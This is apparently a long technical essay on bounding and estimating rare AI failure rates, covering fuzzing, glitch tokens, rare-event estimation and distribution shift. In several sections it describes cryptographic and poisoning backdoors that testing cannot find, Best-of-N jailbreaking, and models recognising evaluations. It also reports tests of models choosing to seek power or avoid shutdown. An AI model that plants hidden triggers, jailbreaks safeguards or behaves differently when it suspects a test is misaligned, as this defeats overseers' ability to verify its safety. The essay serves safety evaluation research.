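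Starting with fewer defects also helps. Ladkin cites a 100,000-line smart-card system, built with rigorous mathematical methods, that had only 0.04 known defects per thousand lines, or four in total. With four defects instead of 100, the worst case falls from 37 million tests to 1.5 million.

Nobody has comparable figures for a model's weights. It isn't clear how to count the defects in a learned model, and retraining a model to remove one failure can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs. The bound therefore applies much better to the code around a model than to the model itself.

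### The cost of the next bug

The logarithm also appears in computer security. *Fuzzing* tests software by generating huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and checking for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzing programs on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would achieve, they counted 64 hours on one machine as one hour on 64 machines. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the results are optimistic.

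On a benchmark of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability (a defect that an attacker can exploit), 512 machines needed less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding *additional* vulnerabilities in the same time took far more machines. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities, so each new vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines. Böhme and Falk explain this with the same survival calculation as above. Some vulnerabilities are much easier to hit than others. A fuzzer on a single machine found one of them within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, while two others never turned up.

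They give a hypothetical example in which Google has stopped finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more. This favors defenders who fix what they find, although an attacker may need only one bug. For a self-modifying system, it means that a gate needs little computation to check whether a candidate has reintroduced an old defect, but far more to find a new one.

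Discovery doesn't always slow down smoothly. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the program's code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library LibXML2, progress suddenly sped up late in the tests. Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer for three months to investigate, and found two separate phases of steady discovery. A long period without new discoveries can therefore mean the fuzzer hasn't yet reached some part of the program, not that little is left to find.

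Later experiments show how much effort goes into finding the same defects again. Shape of Code (2023) describes one in which researchers ran eight fuzzers on the image-processing program JasPer, most of them well over a thousand times, and found 77 distinct coding mistakes. The researchers didn't fix the mistakes, so the fuzzers kept running into the same ones, and each crash usually ended the run.

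The exponential growth in testing effort applies to one fuzzer used in one way. In November 2024 Google reported that AI-written fuzzing programs, which sent inputs to parts of the code that earlier ones had not reached, had found 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had probably been there for two decades. A defect's rate, λ, depends on how the tester chooses the inputs, and this defect's rate under the old tests was effectively zero, so running them on more machines would not have found it.

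### Words that a model cannot repeat

Littlewood and Strigini point out that software can pass tests at extreme inputs and still fail on inputs in between, because its outputs can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Engineers in other fields can often test a few extreme cases and trust everything in between. For example, a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 20-tonne one. Software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress such as weight.

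Language models have this problem too, even though their internal arithmetic is mostly smooth. Their input is made of discrete tokens, so it can't change gradually. The choice of each next token is also discrete, so a tiny change in the probabilities can select a different word and change the rest of the answer.

For example, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain tokens in their own vocabulary. When asked to, the models produced an unrelated word, changed the subject or insulted the user. One of the tokens was the username of a prolific Reddit poster. This probably happened because OpenAI built the vocabulary from text in which such strings were common, then trained the models on text in which the strings were rare, so the models never learned what to do with them.

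Almost no one types these strings, so a random sample of real conversations would be very unlikely to contain one. But a tester who asked the model to repeat each of its roughly 50,000 tokens would find the defect in an afternoon. Rumbelow and Watkins instead found it while studying how the model represents tokens internally. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published an automatic method that uses a model's weights to find candidate tokens and then confirms them with prompts. They found such tokens in many other models.

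The defect was easy to find once someone knew what kind of input to try. Other defects may depend on a particular combination of wording, topic and position in a long conversation, and no list of such combinations exists. Even the right prompt may not reveal the defect, since the model may misbehave on only a small share of attempts, and that share varies from prompt to prompt.

### Triggers that testing cannot find

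The worst case is a defect that someone has hidden on purpose. A *backdoor* makes a model behave normally except on inputs that meet a secret condition, called the trigger. If the trigger is long and arbitrary, random tests have almost no chance of meeting it (a later section calculates this chance). A tester might hope to do better by using the model's earlier answers to choose each new test.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing can fail completely to find a defect. Their method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In outline, the altered model gives the output the attacker wants if its input contains a valid signature, and otherwise answers exactly as the original model would. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester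 without the key would have to forge a signature, which is believed to be infeasible with any realistic amount of computing.

In the survival formula, λ is effectively zero for any test that someone without the key can devise, so the defect survives any feasible number of tests. The failure rate is also effectively zero in ordinary use, but it rises to 100% on the inputs that the key holder chooses to send.

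The theorem applies to any model, provided the signature scheme is secure, the tester has limited computing power, and the test is black-box. Someone who could read the altered model might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a tester with the full weights and training data, even though the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. That proof covers particular methods that learn from randomly generated features, and it does not cover the way companies train large language models.

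Attackers often plant backdoors by *poisoning* the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a trigger condition enters training only through the labels on those examples, it cannot be both learnable for the model and cryptographically hard for a defender to learn. If training on the attacker's examples teaches the model the condition, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

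Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker could install the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct it when the secret was a single position in the input. Neither succeeded when the secret made the condition as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's theorem is little help to a tester who has only a clean record, because it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. The theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor, which Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from detecting an unknown one. It also leaves out attackers who write to the weights directly. A self-modifying system with write access to its own weights could do the same, although these results give no reason to think it would create a backdoor by accident.

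### A bug in the compiler

Accidental defects can be nearly as hard to reproduce. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. Claude's servers chose each token using a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. On some chips, the compiled version of this method occasionally returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

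The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools. Because the failure depended on more than the prompt, a tester who ran a million prompts in batches of the wrong size would have missed it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of an answer might not change the final result, so a grader that checks only the result would record a pass.

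In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug, in which the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove what they believed was the cause, and took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. They didn't know that it had also been hiding the compiler bug. A self-modifying system that tidies up its own code could easily remove a similar workaround, and a defect that never caused a failure in the incumbent would then start causing failures in the candidate.

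## Can the rate of a failure be estimated before it has been seen?

A test record with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower. Estimating the rate by *plain sampling* (running the system unchanged and counting its failures) takes far more tests than bounding it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10% takes around 100 billion runs.

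Unlike most software, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is chosen. A tester who can read these probabilities may find that a prompt had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, even though the actual answer was safe. This chance is the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If a demand is one prompt answered once, the failure rate p is the average elicitation probability over the usage distribution.

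### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

One way to use elicitation probabilities is to extrapolate from them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take a set of test prompts, measure each one's elicitation probability q for a chosen behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log q).

The score rises with q. It is about −3.3 when q is one in a trillion, −2.6 when q is one in a million, and 0.4 when q is one half.

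They then rank the prompts by score. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. Let S be the share of prompts that score ψ or more. For high scores, Jones and colleagues assume that

log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that about one prompt in n should reach,

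ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and this is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard curves, and the assumption holds for one of them, the Gumbel curve.

Because of the double logarithm, if we write q as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent on the fitted line by the same factor. Suppose the line for a 1,000-prompt test puts the one-in-100 prompt at 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 prompt at 10^−4. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a reduction in size of one third, so it should shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of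 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen only safe answers.

The main experiments were about misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful information. Jones and colleagues ran the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. They usually defined q as the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities without sampling answers.

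When 900 prompts were used to forecast the probability of failure for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, which went down to 100 prompts, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 34% of the forecasts were underestimates. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated 72% of the time.

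An exact sentence is only one of many forms a harmful answer can take. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted the share that contained a key word. They examined cases in which no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50%, but some prompt in a larger set of up to 10,000 did. In 75% of these cases, the forecast predicted that such a prompt would appear.

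They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

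Small probabilities also add up over many prompts, so a harmful answer can be likely even when no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test prompts with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but they lacked the resources to check.

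### When the test set lacks a type of failure

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer don't show the drop.

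Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, break the forecast error for the riskiest prompt into several parts. One part comes from having only ten points to fit, and on average it raises the forecast for nearly any test size and deployment size that a tester would choose. This is partly because chance scatter in the ten scores tends to make the fitted line too shallow, and a shallower line reaches a higher score by the time S has fallen to 1/n. This upward bias agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low. Another part depends on whether the true curve bends. The forecast is too high if risky prompts thin out faster than a straight line implies, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

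The most dangerous error occurs when the test set happens to contain no examples of a rare type of prompt on which the model does very badly. In one experiment, such prompts make up 0.15% of the total, so a test set of 100 has an 86% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. When the test set has none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them provides no information about the rare type.

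Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a small language model instructed never to reveal a secret password. The line fitted to the test prompts predicted that the worst prompt in deployment would have a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

Their remedy is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly divide a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. On its own, this training often makes a model more predictable by making it worse. In the password illustration, it brought the forecast to 97.8% and the actual figure to 98.3%, so the forecast was accurate but the model nearly always leaked. In their main experiments, they therefore exclude from each step any prompt whose risk the adjustment would raise.

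With that restriction, training Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords it had not trained on. The worst prompt's chance of success fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary training against leaks reduced the leaks just as much, but it improved the forecast less than 20-fold and changed the model's other behaviour over a hundred times more. In a second experiment, where a simple agent crossed a grid with traps, the new training improved the forecast 14-fold and ordinary training 15-fold. The new training did better only after a further statistical correction, when it improved the forecast 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

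The training pool included the rare attacks, so the developer must already be able to generate them. A type of attack that nobody has thought of would be missing from both halves of every split. Self-modification adds a further problem if a system trains itself on this objective and its gate relies on the same forecasts, because the system is then optimising the measure that determines whether it passes the gate.

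### Making the failure common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* provokes the failure on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws outputs from an altered version of the model that fails much more often. Each failure then counts not as one but as a weight,

weight = (probability of this output under the original model) / (probability of this output under the altered model).

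The total weight of the failures, divided by the number of draws, estimates how often the original model fails. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) derives this estimate. The method suits language models because multiplying a model's token probabilities gives the exact probability of any output, even one it would not produce in a million tries.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the wrong folder in response to a certain prompt, and only two outputs, A and B, delete it. The table gives the probabilities of A and B under the original model and under two altered ones.

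| Output | Original model | First altered model | Weight | Second altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.00001 | 10% | 0.000001 |
| B | 9 in 10 million | 9% | 0.00001 | 1 in a billion | 900 |

In 1,000 draws from the first altered model, about 100 are failures. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the number of draws gives the correct rate, one in a million. Plain sampling would take 100 million draws to produce as many failures.

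The second altered model also fails about 100 times in 1,000, but almost always through output A. The estimate is one in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate. About one tester in a million would draw output B, and that tester's estimate would be 0.9. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all possible testers equals the true rate, but nearly every tester gets the same wrong answer and sees no sign of the error.

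In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton applied importance sampling to estimate how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain that Wu and Hilton changed the distribution of prompts but not the model, searching for prompts that made the target token more likely. For the rarest targets, the search often found no prompt that worked, and the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton also tried splitting the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) into two components and recombining them, so that n real examples gave n² artificial ones. This avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the probability, because it treated the two components as independent when they were not.

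Later work mostly keeps the prompt fixed and estimates its elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) does this by sampling from unsafe versions of the model under test, created for the purpose. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such failure.

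Pernice and Aranguri estimate a model's failure rate by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with those of a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse, and measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. They tested the method on requests that the original had refused 100 times out of 100. It needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to identify which of these requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. This result measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, not how close its estimates are to the true rates.

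Both methods depend on having a suitable unsafe model. Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues build theirs using examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure is rare. Yang's group uses *iterative unalignment*, which doesn't require such examples. It starts with a copy of the original model and a *surrogate*, a quantity that rises as the copy gets closer to failing. For an agent that might destroy data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command. Training raises the surrogate step by step, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't concentrate on a few ways of failing. If the weights of the sampled outputs become too uneven, the software strengthens the penalty.

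To check the estimates, Yang and colleagues needed rare events whose true probabilities they could work out. Most of their 319 events were therefore artificial, such as a particular token appearing within the next 10 to 50 tokens. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. The rarest events had probabilities of about one in a billion.

Iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probabilities of rare single tokens in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, while plain sampling needed 92 million. The tokens had probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, and the estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time. Even counting the training of the altered copy, iterative unalignment used about 1/950 as much computation as plain sampling.

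The method reduced the effort much less when the event required three particular words. For the rarest such events, with probabilities of a few in a million, the reduction was 35-fold if the words had to appear in a set order and 11-fold if any order would do, since the altered copy then had to cover every ordering. For the most common ordered event, with a probability of 0.26%, the method took about 59 times as much effort as plain sampling, mostly to train the copy.

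Failure rates are likely to be harder to estimate for longer outputs. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches between the two models multiply. If the altered model makes each token of a failure 1% less likely than the original does, the weight of that failure is about 1.7 after 50 tokens and 23,000 after 1,000, and an agent's run can be far longer.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind applies to only one prompt, so the tester has to average over the usage distribution to get a failure rate. Dorman and colleagues suggest making careful estimates for a few prompts, then extrapolating to many prompts using the method of Jones and colleagues. This would combine the errors of both methods, and the extrapolation would still miss any type of prompt that the sample lacked.

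### Concentrating on promising partial outputs

*Splitting* keeps the original model but changes which of its partial outputs the tester follows up. Suppose an output must pass through six stages to become a failure, and one in ten gets through each stage. The failure probability is then (1/10)^6, or one in a million. The tester starts 1,000 outputs, keeps the 100 or so that pass the first stage, makes ten copies of each, and lets the copies continue independently. After repeating this through all six stages, the tester multiplies the six observed pass rates to estimate the failure probability. In the ideal case, this takes 6,000 partial runs and has a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 19 million complete runs to match that error.

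The software has to guess which half-finished answers are likely to fail, because nothing in the text marks how close each one is to failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique first used to simulate how proteins bind. The software starts a fixed number of answers with equal weights, and pauses every few tokens to group those that seem likely to turn out alike. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that all the groups are about the same size. Each group keeps its total weight, which is divided equally among its members. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail. This estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

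The gains so far are modest. One test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with a prompt that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping compared the model's internal activations early in the story and used a toxicity classifier's score later, which made each sample worth 2.16 plain ones. With the classifier's score alone, each sample was worth only 0.38 plain ones, because an unfinished story's score often doesn't predict whether the story will turn toxic. With random grouping, each was worth 0.18. Even with the best grouping, the spread of the estimates over repeated runs was about one and a half times the probability being estimated.

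Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model with safety training, would comply with harmful requests. In their main comparison, the model complied least often with a request about illegal goods, doing so 0.25% of the time. With 1,024 samples, weighted ensemble sampling was off by 26% and Angell and colleagues' method by 129%. But a failure this common would turn up two or three times in 1,024 plain samples anyway.

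A more distinctive advantage of the technique is that its outputs can be reused if the definition of failure changes later. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of severely toxic stories, then lowered the threshold and used the same outputs to estimate the rate of milder ones. Weighted ensemble sampling with the better groupings gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Two importance-sampling methods, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low because their altered models had been steered towards severe toxicity and produced too few of the milder stories.

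Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how likely a random prompt is to make a model choose a particular token. They use *adaptive multilevel splitting*, in which the software sets the stages as it runs. It starts with the activations that ordinary prompts produce, discards those furthest from making the model choose the target token, copies the rest and shifts the copies slightly. It repeats this until the activations make the model choose the target token. The shifted activations have to stay realistic, and the software checks this against a statistical distribution fitted to real ones, so any flaw in the fit carries over to the estimate. The tests used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion.

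### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Whether Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beats Wu and Hilton's recombined activations depends on how errors are scored. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. The recombined activations could do better if underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because they tend to overestimate.

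The usual error measures work poorly for such small rates. Under relative squared error, a method that always estimates zero scores 1, while a method whose estimates are ten times too high scores 81, so the useless method appears far better. Comparing logarithms instead gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, but a single estimate of zero then has infinite error and makes the average infinite.

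A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest estimate. Parulekar and Liu construct a family of proper rules for rare events. If the true probability is r and the estimate is s, the penalty is

∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = s.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. Ignoring ε, the penalties for an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low are equal when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times that for the high one. A gate used to decide whether a candidate may run should probably use the higher α, since an estimate that is too low may let a dangerous system through.

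Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the error in orders of magnitude that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. They prefer it to an average because importance sampling occasionally produces very large overestimates, like the 0.9 in the folder example. A modest number of runs may contain none of these, which makes the average error look much smaller than it is. Their measure avoids this by ignoring the worst 5% of estimates.

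### How large the gains are

These results come from different models, events and measures of success, so the gains below are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What the tests measured | Probability of the event | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe versions (Angell and colleagues) | Harmful outputs on misuse and misalignment benchmarks | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
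| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Compliance with harmful requests, Qwen 3 4B | Down to about 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer samples, for ranking requests |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | One chosen token, GPT-2 Small | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | About 950 to 1,750 times less computation |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Three chosen words, GPT-2 Small | 1 to 4 in a million | 11 to 35 times less computation |
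| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Toxic stories, 33-million-parameter model | About 1 in 80,000 | 0.18 to 2.16 times, depending on the grouping |

The biggest gains come from the most artificial events, but rarity explains part of the difference. The cost of plain sampling grows in proportion to 1/p, while the cost of importance sampling grows much more slowly, so the same method looks better on rarer events. Nobody has shown a gain of several hundredfold on a realistic failure, partly because checking it would take so many plain samples. (Whether such gains could keep pace with a growing system is a separate question.)

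### Failures that these methods cannot reach

All of these methods require someone to name the failure in advance. Jones and colleagues use a target sentence or key word, Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, and Liu and colleagues use a score. A precise estimate of how often a model explains a dangerous synthesis is no evidence about how often it sabotages code. With plain sampling, however, a person reading ordinary outputs may notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for. This matters for a self-modifying system because a modification may introduce a kind of failure that nobody anticipated.

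The grader must also recognise the failure when it occurs, and importance sampling makes false alarms distort the estimate much more. In the folder example, a real failure drawn from the first altered model has a weight of 0.00001, but a harmless output typically has a weight of about 1.1. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 draws, the estimate rises from one in a million to about one in 900. A reviewer can catch this error by checking the flagged outputs with the largest weights. That check can't find failures the grader missed, because they are never flagged and add nothing to the estimate.

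The altered distribution must also reach every region where the failure occurs. Schwarzer and Niekum note that building such a distribution generally takes the same information that importance sampling is supposed to provide. Yang and colleagues' penalty helps spread the altered model over the ways of failing that the surrogate favours, but it can't recover any that the surrogate misses. The weights of the sampled outputs may be even and show no sign of a problem, as with the second altered model in the folder example, because the missing failures are not in the sample.

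None of these methods works against a backdoor that responds only to a valid digital signature. On every prompt that a tester without the key can write, the altered model answers exactly as the original would, so the ten highest scores are the same with or without the backdoor. Importance sampling over outputs doesn't help either, because the prompt lacks a valid signature. Splitting works only if some partial results are measurably closer to failure than others, and a nearly correct forged signature is no closer to being accepted than a random string.

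The calculations also assume that the deployed system behaves as its token probabilities imply. The compiler bug in Claude's servers broke that assumption by sometimes supplying the wrong candidates for the next token. A tester who calculated elicitation probabilities on a machine without the bug would have got accurate figures for the model but missed the failures users were seeing.

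## What do test results say about use that differs from the tests?

In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. He had noticed the errors while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. The chip divided using a lookup table with five wrong entries, which most divisions never used.

Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. In December IBM, which was developing a rival chip, put the figure at once in 24 days and stopped shipping computers that contained Intel's chip. Both estimates were for the same defect, but the companies made different assumptions about use.

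| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 9 million days, or about 25,000 years | 24 days |

Both published figures roughly follow from these assumptions. The two figures differ by a factor of 4,200 because of how many divisions the user is assumed to make, and by a further factor of 90 because of which numbers the user is assumed to divide. Intel treated all pairs of numbers as equally likely. In real spreadsheets, some numbers are more common than others, and the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that values just below a whole number, such as 4.999999, triggered the defect unusually often. Rounding errors produce many such values.

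Intel and IBM imagined different Pentium users, and neither was typical of everyone. IBM's user recalculated a spreadsheet for 15 minutes a day, at about 4,700 divisions a second. At that speed, Intel's user would finish a day's divisions in a fifth of a second. No single failure rate for the Pentium could settle the companies' dispute, because a failure rate depends on both the system and its usage distribution.

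### Carrying a bound over to different use

If the usage distribution changes after testing, a tester can sometimes adjust the result instead of starting again. Let t(x) be the share of tests that consist of input x, u(x) that input's share of real use, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. Suppose no input is more than w times as frequent in use as in testing, so that u(x) ≤ w·t(x) for every x. Then

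failure rate in use = Σ u(x)f(x) ≤ w · Σ t(x)f(x) = w × (failure rate in testing).

Multiplying any upper bound on the tested failure rate by w therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate in real use, with the same confidence.

For example, suppose a coding agent passes 300,000 tests drawn at random from last year's tasks. By the 3/p rule, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 100,000 tasks from that year's mixture. Database work made up 1% of last year's tasks but makes up 20% of this year's, and nothing else has become more common. Therefore w is 20, and the bound for this year is one in 5,000. The agent's failure rate would reach that bound if all its failures came from database tasks and it failed on one in 1,000 of them. If all its failures came from other work, its failure rate would have fallen slightly. To restore the bound of one in 100,000, the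 agent would have to pass another 300,000 tests drawn from this year's mixture, or a total of 6 million from last year's.

The value of w is hard to know because most long prompts occur only once, so nobody can compare their frequencies one by one. A tester has to compare the frequencies of categories instead, and assume that the inputs within each category haven't changed. If this year's databases are far larger than any in last year's tests, the true w is much higher than 20, but the tester can't tell that from the category figures.

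For an input that the tests could never produce, t(x) is zero and no value of w is large enough. If such inputs make up a share ε of real use, the best available bound is

w × (tested bound) + ε.

If one in 1,000 of this year's tasks involves a tool that did not exist last year, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate rises from one in 5,000 to about one in 830. More tests of the old kind can't bring the bound below one in 1,000.

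The first Ariane 5 rocket failed on this type of input in June 1996. It reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and a number derived from that speed became too large for the 16 bits the program allowed for it. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The number never got that big on an Ariane 4 flight path, so more successful Ariane 4 flights would have given no evidence about whether the software could handle a larger one. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance system on Ariane 5's flight path.

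### Changes in the world and in what users ask

The questions people ask can change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as news events, exams or software releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during that time, so outside events probably caused only part of the variation.

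Users also give a system harder and longer tasks as it becomes more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone doubles every few months. This finding is about what models can do rather than what people ask of them, but people have little reason to keep giving an agent ten-minute tasks once it can complete tasks that would take a person a day.

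Longer tasks fail more often even if the agent is equally reliable at every step, because small failure rates compound over many steps. A developer can use the failure rate per step to predict failures on longer tasks only if late steps resemble early ones, but by step 900 an agent is working mostly from files and notes it wrote itself.

For a self-modifying system, this kind of shift is partly a result of success. Each improvement that the gate accepts may attract tasks that were not among the gate's tests. (How much the old tests still count once the system has changed is a separate problem, and it would arise even if users never changed their habits.)

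### People who look for failures

An attacker chooses inputs because they make the system fail. A prompt that no ordinary user would type can make up all of an attacker's use, so no realistic w applies. The failure rate then matters less than the effort needed to find one input that causes a failure.

Small changes to a harmful request are often enough to make a model answer it. In December 2024, John Hughes and colleagues described an attack called Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes a request's capital letters and scrambles some of its words, repeating this until the model complies. With up to 10,000 variants per request, the attack got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester who tried each request only a few times could have concluded that both models were much safer.

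Those models are now old. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that safeguards had improved but still had vulnerabilities, and that protection varied widely between developers and types of misuse. An average over all attacks would therefore be misleading, because attackers can choose the weakest point. They can also publish a prompt that works, which may then become common among people who could not have found it themselves.

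### Models that recognise tests

A test can have the same mixture of tasks as real use and still differ from it because the model can recognise the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is, or may be, under test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, then tests that found no failures while it was suspicious may be no evidence about how it acts when it isn't.

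AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. As a worst case, suppose the model never suspects a test in real use, and its behaviour when it suspects one is no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Then only the other 4% of tests count. Cases without suspicion are 25 times as frequent in use as in testing, so w is 25. Ten thousand clean tests would normally bound the failure rate at about one in 3,300, but here they would bound it at only about one in 130. The bound would be weaker still if the model had suspicions it did not write down.

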